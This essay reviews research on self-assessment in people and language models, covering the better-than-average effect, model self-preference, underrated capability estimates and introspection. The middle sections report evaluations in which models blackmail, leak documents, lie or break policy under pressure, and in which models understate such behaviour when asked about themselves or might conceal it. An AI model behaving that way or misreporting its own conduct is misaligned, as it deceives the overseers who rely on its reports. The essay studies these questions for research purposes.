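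A third possibility is that people compare themselves with others by thinking mostly about themselves. Someone who drives without trouble feels like a good driver and forgets that most other people also drive without trouble. The effect shrinks when the question is reversed, so that people rate how honest the average person is compared with them. But this focus on oneself can't be the only cause, because the effect is still 0.70 when people rate themselves and others separately.

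People may also have a poor idea of what the average person is like. They rate their romantic partners, and even randomly chosen strangers, above average, so perhaps any specific person compares well with an abstract group. However, people also rate themselves above particular individuals, which this account doesn't explain.

### Skills on which people rate themselves below average

In 1999, Justin Kruger asked 37 Cornell students to rank themselves on eight skills and found that they didn't claim to be above average at the difficult ones. If they simply wanted to feel superior, they should have claimed to be above average at those too. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated his study with online workers, 240 of whom rated the original skills. The table gives the average percentile at which people placed themselves. Accurate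 answers would average about 50 for every skill.

| Skill | Kruger's students | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 59 | 71 |
| Driving | 65 | 65 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 | 61 |
| Saving money | 62 | 63 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 |

Skills differ in more than difficulty, so Korbmacher and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to rate themselves on an easier or harder version of the same skill. People asked about driving an automatic car in their own country placed themselves at the 66th percentile, while those asked about driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road, placed themselves at the 41st. Saving money was an exception, since people gave nearly the same answer for saving 3% of their income as for saving 20%.

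This is good evidence for the two accounts that don't depend on vanity. People know they juggle badly but don't allow enough for how badly everyone else juggles. Their ratings of their own skill also predicted the percentile they gave themselves much better than their ratings of other people's skill did.

The separate ratings help show whether people misjudge others or just neglect them when comparing themselves with others. For the easier versions, participants rated themselves 6.64 out of 10 on average and others 6.59, yet they placed themselves at the 59th percentile. They had apparently neglected their own opinion of other people. For the harder versions, they rated themselves 4.77 and others 5.06, so they also seem to have thought other people were better than them at hard things.

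Vanity may still play some part. Participants found the hard skills less desirable than the easy ones, so they had less reason to claim to be good at them. These results also don't explain why criticism makes people rate themselves more highly. But the difficulty of a skill can determine whether people overrate or underrate themselves, so a reader needs to know how hard the skill is before discounting a claim to be better than average at it.

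### Predictions of generosity

Someone who claims to be more generous than average could be overestimating their own generosity or underestimating other people's. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning separated these errors in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000) by comparing people's predictions about themselves and others with what people did.

In one study, researchers asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. 83% said they would, and the students predicted that 56% of their peers would. In the end, 43% bought one. In another study, people predicted how much of a $5 payment they would give to charity. On average, they expected to give $2.44 and thought others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

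Epley and Dunning found that people were somewhat too optimistic about how generously others would behave, and much more so about themselves. People used information about how others had behaved when predicting other people's behaviour, but were reluctant to apply it to themselves because their own good intentions seemed like better evidence. Asking people what others would do is therefore often a better way to predict generous behaviour than asking what they would do themselves.

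### The altruism gap in language models

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, looked for a similar gap in 24 models. Each model rated its agreement with 15 statements about its own altruism on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5%. The models then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 dilemmas, each presented three times. They chose the generous option 65.6% of the time.

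For eighteen of the models, self-reported altruism was at least five points higher than the altruism they showed. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, at 89% reported and 56% shown. Self-reported altruism was lower than shown altruism for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81% reported, 85% shown) and Llama 3.1 8B (45% reported, 62% shown).

The 12-point average gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction of being generous 77.5% of the time. In the dilemmas, the model also had to advise a friend, and some of the choices were extreme, such as donating all of $100 or keeping all of it. Another dilemma was whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model that values helping people could reasonably recommend waiting.

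In a pilot version with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time. The 65.6% rate of generosity therefore applies only when models can't give their usual balanced answer.

Andric also measured tracking and found a correlation of .36 between claimed and shown altruism, but with 24 models the confidence interval runs from −.04 to .66. If the true correlation is .36, the model that claims more altruism in a pair is the more generous one about 62% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

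To follow Epley and Dunning's design more closely, researchers could ask each model in how many of the 17 dilemmas it would recommend the generous option, and in how many another model would, then compare both predictions with the actual counts. Blandfort and Pawar came closer to this design, and the models they tested predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

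### Preference for an assigned identity

Someone might also ask ChatGPT whether it is better than Claude. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on the preferences behind such comparisons. In the basic task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of two model names beside each. A score of 100% means the model always gave the pleasant words to one name and the unpleasant words to the other, and 50% means no preference.

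The researchers first tested GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website, where hidden instructions apparently identify it as ChatGPT. They then used OpenAI's programming interface, which let them leave those instructions out or write their own.

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Preference for GPT over Claude | Preference for GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 90% | 98% |
| Programming interface, no identity | 51% | 53% |
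| Programming interface, "ChatGPT" | 91% | 94% |
| Programming interface, the rival's name | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference was for whichever name the instructions gave the model, whether or not that name was its own. It appeared even for Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues had invented. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that it showed no clear preference between Gemini and GPT when the instructions identified it as GPT.

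The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name wasn't enough to cause one. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced their bias. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-play, but a model told it is ChatGPT could follow both instructions by playing a ChatGPT that believes itself to be neutral. Models given no identity still paired words like "me" with pleasant words, which is a better argument against role-play. But that could simply reflect how people write about themselves, which doesn't require the model to have any attachment to itself.

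The bias also affected judgments that sound more serious, such as ratings of job candidates. When its instructions identified it as ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a score of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When the instructions identified it as Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. These differences are small, but they could decide which of two closely matched candidates is chosen.

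A model's praise for its own brand is no evidence of the brand's quality, because the same model will praise a rival if told that it is the rival. Anyone using a model to compare products can repeat the question after assigning the model a different identity, and disregard the answer if it changes.

### Judging answers against other models' answers

A model can also favour its own answers when they are unlabelled. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models answer questions about long passages and then judge pairs of unlabelled answers, including their own. They kept only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, so they could compare how often each model picked its own answer with how often that answer was the right one.

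DeepSeek-V3 judged that it beat the other models 73% of the time, but the actual figure was 66%. The stronger models generally overstated their win rate, while the weaker ones understated it and often picked another model's wrong answer over their own correct one.

This is roughly the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most. But the figures for weaker models are less reliable, because Mahbub and Feng discarded judgments that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers, and the weaker models made more such judgments.

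Part of the stronger models' bias came from recognising their own style. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of a model's answer with synonyms, the model recognised the answer less often and was less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. But when they had the judging model rewrite the competitor's answer in its own style, the bias grew. With the difference in style gone, the model apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

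Bias that comes from a mistaken belief is hard to remove. A model that believes option B is correct will pick B when answering and will usually approve of B when judging, even if the answer's author is disguised. It is safer to have people or a different model judge the answers. A different model can still share the mistake, so its judgments need to be checked against some known answers.

### Models that underrate their abilities

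So far most of the errors have been flattering, but recent models often underrate what they can do. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without instructions that named them. The models could name their family, such as Claude, but not their version or whether they belonged to one of the family's larger or smaller lines.

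Models don't always give their own names correctly either. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that about 60% of the 190 models tested gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, introduced itself as Claude.

Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the index, gave a similar estimate to Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models. The estimates were therefore biased low and, at least for this pair, failed to track differences in capability. Variengien calls these quick experimental results, so the exact sizes of the errors may not replicate.

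The low estimates seem to conflict with *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, in which every model overestimated its chance of solving programming tasks. But that study used older models and asked about specific tasks. A model given a specific task may see a promising approach and miss the difficulties, while a model asked about its general ability has to rely on what it has read about AI. Nobody has yet asked the same models both kinds of question in a way that would settle whether this explains the difference.

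### Old text about weaker models

A model learns about AI from text that people wrote before its training ended. That text can't contain the model's own test results, and much of it describes earlier, weaker systems. If the model estimates its abilities from this text, its estimates will be too low whenever AI is improving quickly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading models gain 15 points a year on a capability scale and the typical description in the training text is two years out of date. A leading model that rates itself as a typical AI system will underestimate itself by 30 points. A smaller model released on the same day and trained on the same text, but 20 points weaker, will give the same estimate and underestimate itself by only 10 points. This would explain why Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 rated themselves alike.

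Descriptions of character don't go out of date in the same way. Developers have described their assistants as helpful and honest for years, and they train each new model to act accordingly. Those descriptions are partly aspirations, so a model that repeats them will overrate itself. A model that answers from text about AI assistants can therefore underrate its mathematical ability and overrate its honesty.

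Variengien favours this explanation for the modesty about ability, and one of the results supports it. The models barely changed their estimates when they had web access and could test themselves with code. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and assuming that they must be a later model, which affected their estimates more than solving a hard problem did.

Developers could also have trained models to sound humble about their abilities, which would produce much the same answers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give a model accurate, recent descriptions of its own generation of models. Its ability estimates should then rise if old text is the cause, but stay low if trained humility is.

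### Average compared with whom

For a person, "average" usually means other people of about the same age or occupation. A model could be comparing itself with people, with other current models or with earlier versions of itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead the index. Suppose, then, that Fable 5.2 claims to be better than average at demanding work:

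| Comparison group | Is the claim right? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other current models | Probably | It is one of the two leaders on the index |
| Earlier Claude models | Probably | The index also ranks older models |
| Epoch AI's employees | No, on these tasks | It fell short of the standard for staff |
| The average adult | Unknown | The tests had no such comparison |

The first two answers are probable, not certain, because the index measures general capability, and a model could lead it without being the best at a particular job. Epoch AI's employees are also a demanding comparison group, since most people would presumably struggle with their work too.

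Whether a model is better than average also depends on which models it is compared with. Hundreds are available, many of them small or old, so the flagship models of several companies could all be above the median. If most users choose those flagships, most conversations will be with an above-average model. The finding that too many people claim to be above average therefore doesn't justify dismissing the same claim from a leading model.

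It is more useful to ask a model for a number, and to specify whom it is being compared with, than to ask whether it is better than average. A law firm could ask a model how many of 50 contract summaries it wrote would contain a serious error, then ask it to estimate the same number for a named competitor and for the firm's junior lawyers. Comparing each estimate with the actual count would show whether the model was misjudging itself or the others. To get those counts, the firm needs summaries of the same contracts from all three, with the writers' names removed, and a reviewer who didn't write any of them.

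## Testing whether the report beats an outsider's guess

A self-report can be accurate without showing any self-knowledge. If you predict that you will be nervous before speaking to a thousand people, you will probably be right, but so would a stranger who made the same prediction about you. To find out whether you know something about yourself in particular, someone has to compare your prediction with an outsider's guess based on the same information.

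*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares models' judgments of their own sampling temperature with other models' guesses. Models can often tell whether a sentence they have just written came from a high or a low temperature, but according to a summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, they were no better at this than other models shown the same prompt and sentence. The models that wrote the sentences were mostly judging by style. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, they generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and when asked for a "factual" one, they reported a low temperature.

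The writers' reports gave no sign of privileged access, which is a source of information about one's own states that an equally informed outsider lacks. A self-report doesn't have to be more accurate than the outsider's guess to contain such information, but it has to add something to it. Suppose a model's self-reports correlate .40 with its behaviour and an outsider's guesses correlate .50. The partial correlation shows how much of the link between the self-reports and the behaviour remains after allowing for the guesses:

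(r_SB − r_SO × r_OB) / √((1 − r_SO²)(1 − r_OB²))

Here S is the self-reports, O is the outsider's guesses and B is the behaviour. If the self-reports and the guesses correlate .80, the result is 0, so anyone who has the guesses can ignore the self-reports. If they correlate only .20, the result is .35, and both are worth having.

### How well other people know us

Psychologists can easily use people's friends, relatives and colleagues as outsiders. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies in which other people rated the personalities of about 44,000 individuals. The table shows how strongly people's self-ratings correlated with a rating from one other person.

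| Rater | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | .48 | .42 | .43 | .43 | .37 |
| Friend | .40 | .38 | .33 | .37 | .29 |
| Work colleague | .24 | .18 | .14 | .20 | .23 |
| Stranger | .22 | .13 | .08 | .12 | .09 |

On some traits, colleagues agree with a person's self-ratings hardly more than strangers do, even though they may see the person every day. Connelly and Ones conclude that closeness matters more than frequent contact. Supervisors probably agree with self-ratings no more than colleagues do, since Zell and Krizan found an average correlation of .22 between self-rated ability and subjective judgments such as supervisors' ratings.

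Some of this disagreement is noise in one rater's opinion. Two outsiders' ratings of the same person usually correlate only .30 to .45, so a reliable average takes five to ten raters. Zola, Condon and Revelle, in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found higher agreement between self-ratings and outsiders' ratings, with correlations of .63 to .72 for four of the traits and .42 for openness. However, everyone in their sample had volunteered, and volunteers may choose raters who know them unusually well.

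Two people can agree and both be wrong, so Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared self-ratings and other people's ratings with behaviour. Four friends and up to four strangers rated each of her 165 participants, who also rated themselves and then took a series of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, and everyone judged extraversion about equally well.

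Vazire explains this pattern by how visible a trait is and how much people care about it. Anxiety is hard to see from outside, so the anxious person has better evidence of it than an observer does. Intelligence is easier to see, but people care so much about being intelligent that they judge their own intelligence poorly.

In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality. Some rated themselves too high and others too low, so vanity alone doesn't explain the poor judgment. People close to them often rated them higher than they rated themselves, but still gave the highest ratings to the smartest and best-looking people, so these ratings tracked the truth despite their bias. From this and earlier work, including Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, which checked ratings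 against people's daily behaviour, Vazire concluded that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

Outsiders do better still at predicting performance. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted academic and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, found that observers' ratings added to self-ratings in predicting job performance, but self-ratings added nothing meaningful to observers' ratings. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, which used 291 raters of 97 people, found that even acquaintances who knew someone only outside work predicted performance better than that person did.

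People rate themselves about as favourably as their friends rate them, which suggests that self-ratings are not mainly flattery. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, 2019) compared self-ratings with other people's ratings in 152 samples containing 33,033 people and found an average difference of only −.038 standard deviations. Self-ratings were moderately more favourable only when compared with strangers' ratings.

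This result limits how much general self-flattery can explain, but it doesn't show that the self-ratings are accurate, because friends like the people they rate and may flatter them just as much. If so, the result would also fit the better-than-average effect, since a person and their friends could all rate that person above an average stranger.

### Asking the same question without "you"

For a language model, the outsider could be another model or anyone with a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar designed their study around such outsiders.

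Three of the nine tests use exam questions. They measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and how often it picks an option it believes is wrong because that option earns more points. Another test looks for demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole. Two measure lying and the use of a forbidden tool under pressure. Two more use the same simulated airline conversations to count how often the model breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. The last uses invented scenarios in which the model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

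The final version of each test has between 7 and 33 situations. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each situation and correlated those rates with the predicted rates. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They wrote down their main claims before scoring the final predictions, and most held up.

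A low correlation might only mean that the behaviour was measured imprecisely. Suppose a model's true rates differ between situations with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured rate has an error of about 10 points. Half the variance in the measured rates is then noise, so even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only √.5, or about .71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for every model on every test, and dropped the cases where it was below .71.

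| What the prediction was based on | Who answered, and about whom | Mean r |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | The model, about itself | +.19 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +.28 |
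| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves, averaged | +.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (the cross-model mean) | +.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped the models considerably, but they did at least as well on the generic-agent question, which asks about "capable AI agents in general" (+.28), as on the question about "you" (+.24). The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −.10 to +.03), but a model with useful private knowledge should have done better when asked about itself.

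One objection is that a model asked about AI agents might imagine itself. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the questions to remove the word "you" from the description, and the two versions still tied, at +.37 and +.38 on the development questions. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the test items still address the model directly. In another development check, models predicted how other, named models would do on exam subjects, and their predictions fitted their own results (+.28) better than those of the model they were asked about (+.21). So reading an item may bring a little of a model's own behaviour into its answer, even when the question isn't about that model.

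The +.35 correlation for other models' answers overstates their advantage over self-report, because averaging several models' answers removes random error. A fairer comparison pairs one model's answers with one model's behaviour. Models' answers then correlated +.27 with their own behaviour and +.25 with other models' behaviour, so they had almost no advantage in describing themselves.

Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, but it may just be better at reading records. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records. The average correlation was about the same whether a model read its own record (+.24) or another's (+.25).

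### How much there was to know

The cross-model mean has the highest correlation, but it uses measurements that the models never saw. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a score that a self-report has to beat. They use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

1 − (correlation with the cross-model mean / noise ceiling)²

For exam accuracy this share is only about .04, because models do badly on the same subjects. Even a self-report that captured everything specific to the model would hardly improve on the cross-model mean, so the weak self-reports on exams are little evidence against self-knowledge. For breaking airline policy the share is about .97, which left much more room for improvement, yet the self-reports had a correlation of +.01 when the models saw a description and +.11 when they saw the exact items. This is stronger evidence against self-knowledge,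 though each model had only seven airline situations and saw only the start of each conversation.

After controlling for the cross-model mean, the plain self-reports had a partial correlation of +.04 with behaviour, which is compatible with zero. For self-reports based on the exact items, the partial correlation was +.12 (95% confidence interval +.05 to +.20). The higher correlation may reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, or careful reading of the items may have revealed something that the other models' average missed.

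The models might have been withholding what they knew. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique for sensitive subjects, in which the model reports how many things on a list it would do without identifying which ones, but it recovered nothing. Rewording a question in slang and adding that models do this all the time stopped one model's denials and produced a correlation of +.47, but it didn't work on the others. Deliberate concealment therefore remains possible, but no method uncovered it across the models.

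### What the word "you" changes

The word "you" had one clear effect, the 15-point drop in predictions on the six tests of harmful behaviour, which shrank to 9 points when the models saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, "you" raised the predictions, so the shift is towards flattering numbers and not just low ones. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves a little less weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

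The result doesn't conflict with the tiny difference Kim and colleagues found in people. Kim and colleagues compared two views of the same person, while Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's view of itself with its view of a typical agent. A closer human parallel is Epley and Dunning's flower sale, in which students expected to be more generous than their peers.

Models also seem to give different kinds of answer to the two questions. They tend to state a policy when asked what they would do, such as "I would not", which amounts to a rate of exactly 0, but tend to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the development tests, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about agents in general.

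0 was sometimes the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, never took the harmful action in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave such cases out because a behaviour that never varies can't correlate with anything. But this also removed these cases from the bias figures, and the models' average understatement of 19 points would be somewhat smaller if correct denials counted.

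These gaps also make it harder to tell whether larger models know themselves better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation for the leading models' self-reports was only .02 higher than for the smaller models', but the confidence interval runs from −.12 to +.17. Across all twelve entries, self-reports tended to be more accurate in models with higher exam scores (r = .48), though with so few entries this could be chance. The study found no clear improvement with scale, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

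### Training a model to predict itself

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on new examples) to predict features of their own short answers. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of its reply if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would reply "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

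Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of task, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

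Another result is harder to explain by training data alone. The examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models also predicted fairly well how likely their second and third choices were.

Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This suggests that the predictions depended on the model's current behaviour, but the new training could have changed both separately.

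The advantage disappeared for the behaviour that matters most to users. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's response correctly 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of their longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Predicting the second letter of a short answer has little practical use, because anyone can find it by running the model.

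Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about its tendencies hardly improved (r = +.18 before and +.19 after). Predicting single answers and reporting general tendencies appear to be separate abilities.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on records of how often they said yes to various types of question. The models became much better at predicting their own tendency to agree, but the training changed that tendency, by between 4 and 27 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5 72B's predictions then fitted its old behaviour (r = .95) better than its new behaviour (.85), so it was partly describing how it behaved before the training. They say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but by their own figures its predictions fitted the new behaviour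 better (.93 against .74). A developer who trains a model to describe itself therefore has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to other tests.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. If a model is given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of its continuation, it may first work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". You could do much the same if someone asked for the last letter of the first animal that comes to mind. You wouldn't need any stored facts about yourself, only the ability to think of an animal without saying it.

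This explains why GPT-4o can't catch up by studying examples of Llama's answers. GPT-4o can run only its own network, which might continue the phrase with "Everest". This also explains the failures, because a model can work out one word internally but not a whole story. It also can't find out how often it gives in by imagining one reply, because that rate depends on many conversations.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that self-simulation counts as privileged access but doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own processing. The model runs the process that produces its answers without observing that process. This weakens Binder and colleagues' hope that a model could one day report its goals or feelings in a similar way, because reporting a goal would take more than the ability to produce its next word early.

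### Similarity between models

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so Llama's advantage could also arise because models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test that accounts for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

Song and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The difference between a model's log probabilities for the two sentences shows which one it is more likely to write, and by how much. They also asked the model directly which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

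The 21 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training. Song and colleagues concentrated on 294 sentence pairs that the models didn't all judge alike, since easy pairs couldn't have revealed differences between them.

Models did well on grammar whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two were only loosely correlated, never above .25 even within one model. The correlation was higher between similar models, but a model's answers didn't match its own probabilities any better than this similarity would predict. The same was true when models chose the next word of a text, including nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for them to agree on.

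This test is stricter than the one Binder and colleagues used, and in one respect it may be too strict. Suppose that model A's answers really were a noisy readout of A's own probabilities. Their correlation with model B's probabilities would then be

r(A's answers, B's probabilities) = r(A's answers, A's probabilities) × r(A's probabilities, B's probabilities)

This is a straight line that peaks where B is A itself, with no extra jump there, so the absence of a jump can't rule out a readout. But the rest of the pattern counts against one. After allowing for similarity, A's answers matched the probabilities of unrelated models slightly better than A's own, whereas a readout would have put them all on the same line.

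The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues tested models without special training, and the untrained models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at predicting themselves, doing about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training seems to teach a model to use information that it doesn't normally use when it answers questions about itself. On Lindsey's similar reading, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can draw on their own learned concepts, but this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

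A useful experiment would be to train one of Llama's near twins to predict Llama. If the twin did as well as Llama, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. That wouldn't show that Llama's predictions came from general knowledge, because the twin could have succeeded by simulating itself and getting the same answer. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity and check whether its report changes can separate these possibilities more directly.

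Later comparisons also conflict, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's answers. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its other answers more than a different model's explanation did, even when the different model was stronger. Some of that advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning, although models without such reasoning also had the advantage.

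### Language models as observers

Researchers can also simulate friends and colleagues for a model. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) told GPT-4o to play 100 characters with assigned personalities. For each character, fifteen other copies of GPT-4o played relatives, friends and colleagues, talked with the character in five everyday scenarios and then rated its personality. The character also rated itself, and human raters scored a small sample of characters after reading the conversations.

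| Trait | Self-ratings and human ratings (r) | Observers' ratings and human ratings (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.25 | .48 |
| Extraversion | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .42 |

On the fifth trait, conscientiousness, self-ratings matched the human ratings slightly better than the observers' ratings did. The observers' ratings matched better on three of the five traits. Their average became stable with about five to seven observers, roughly the number that Connelly and Ones recommend for rating people when each rater is fairly reliable.

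The self-ratings correlated at least .93 with the personalities that Huang and Hadfi had assigned. The characters mostly repeated their instructions, so the experiment shows little about whether GPT-4o can accurately describe its own usual manner. The comparison was also uneven because the observers and the human raters had seen the conversations, but the characters rated themselves without them. A fairer test would show each character its own conversations before asking for the rating.

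Models used as observers also won't always agree with people, as Contreras's results for responsiveness showed. Their ratings can contain the same errors as the rated model's self-report, just as friends' ratings of each other can be too flattering.

### Making the comparison in practice

Suppose a company wants to know which of 12 kinds of complaint will lead its support model to promise a refund that company policy forbids. For each kind, it can show the model a typical complaint and ask how many times out of 100 it would promise the refund. In a new conversation, it can ask the same question about a capable AI agent in general. It can also ask two or three other models the original question. The complaint and instructions have to be the same each time, or the comparison will partly measure differences in the information provided.

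The company then runs the model on all 12 kinds of situation and checks which set of predictions fits best. A small difference between the sets would be weak evidence. With 12 situations, a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.10 to .83, so the test can't reliably separate a self-report that correlates at .50 from a generic answer at .30. Repeating the comparison for other behaviours would give a clearer result.

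If the self-report has no clear advantage, the generic-agent question is the better choice for harmful behaviour because its answers are less flattering. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the two questions were about equally accurate but often ranked situations differently, so the company shouldn't treat the generic-agent answers as corrected self-reports or expect the same warnings from both.

Measurements of similar models may be more useful than asking either question. They are most reliable for behaviour that models share, such as finding the same exam subjects hard. For breaking airline policy, the average across models had a correlation of −.09 with a model's behaviour, so it didn't help predict that behaviour. Promising forbidden refunds is similar to breaking airline policy, so this company would have to test its own model.

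## Reading an explanation of a decision

People can nearly always say why they chose something, and the reason usually sounds sensible. They may know what influenced them, or they may only know what sort of thing usually influences people. In the second case, a stranger could have guessed everything in their explanation.

### The stockings and the strangers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

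In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of related answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

These explanations are confabulations, meaning they are sincere or fluent but don't describe the real cause. People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact.

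On their own, such cases show only that people are sometimes wrong. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also looked for situations where people would get the causes wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

Nisbett and Wilson's argument depends more on outsiders' guesses. They described the word-pair study to people who hadn't taken part and asked how likely each pair was to affect the answers. These guesses correlated with the students' explanations, but both the guesses and the explanations correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

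Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the same comparison in more detail. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and made four judgments about her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and measured how much each detail changed the average judgment. The women said how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who hadn't seen the file guessed how much each detail would influence their own judgments.

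| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses (r) | Readers' reports and real effects (r) |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible | .77 | .11 |
| How intelligent | .99 | .94 |

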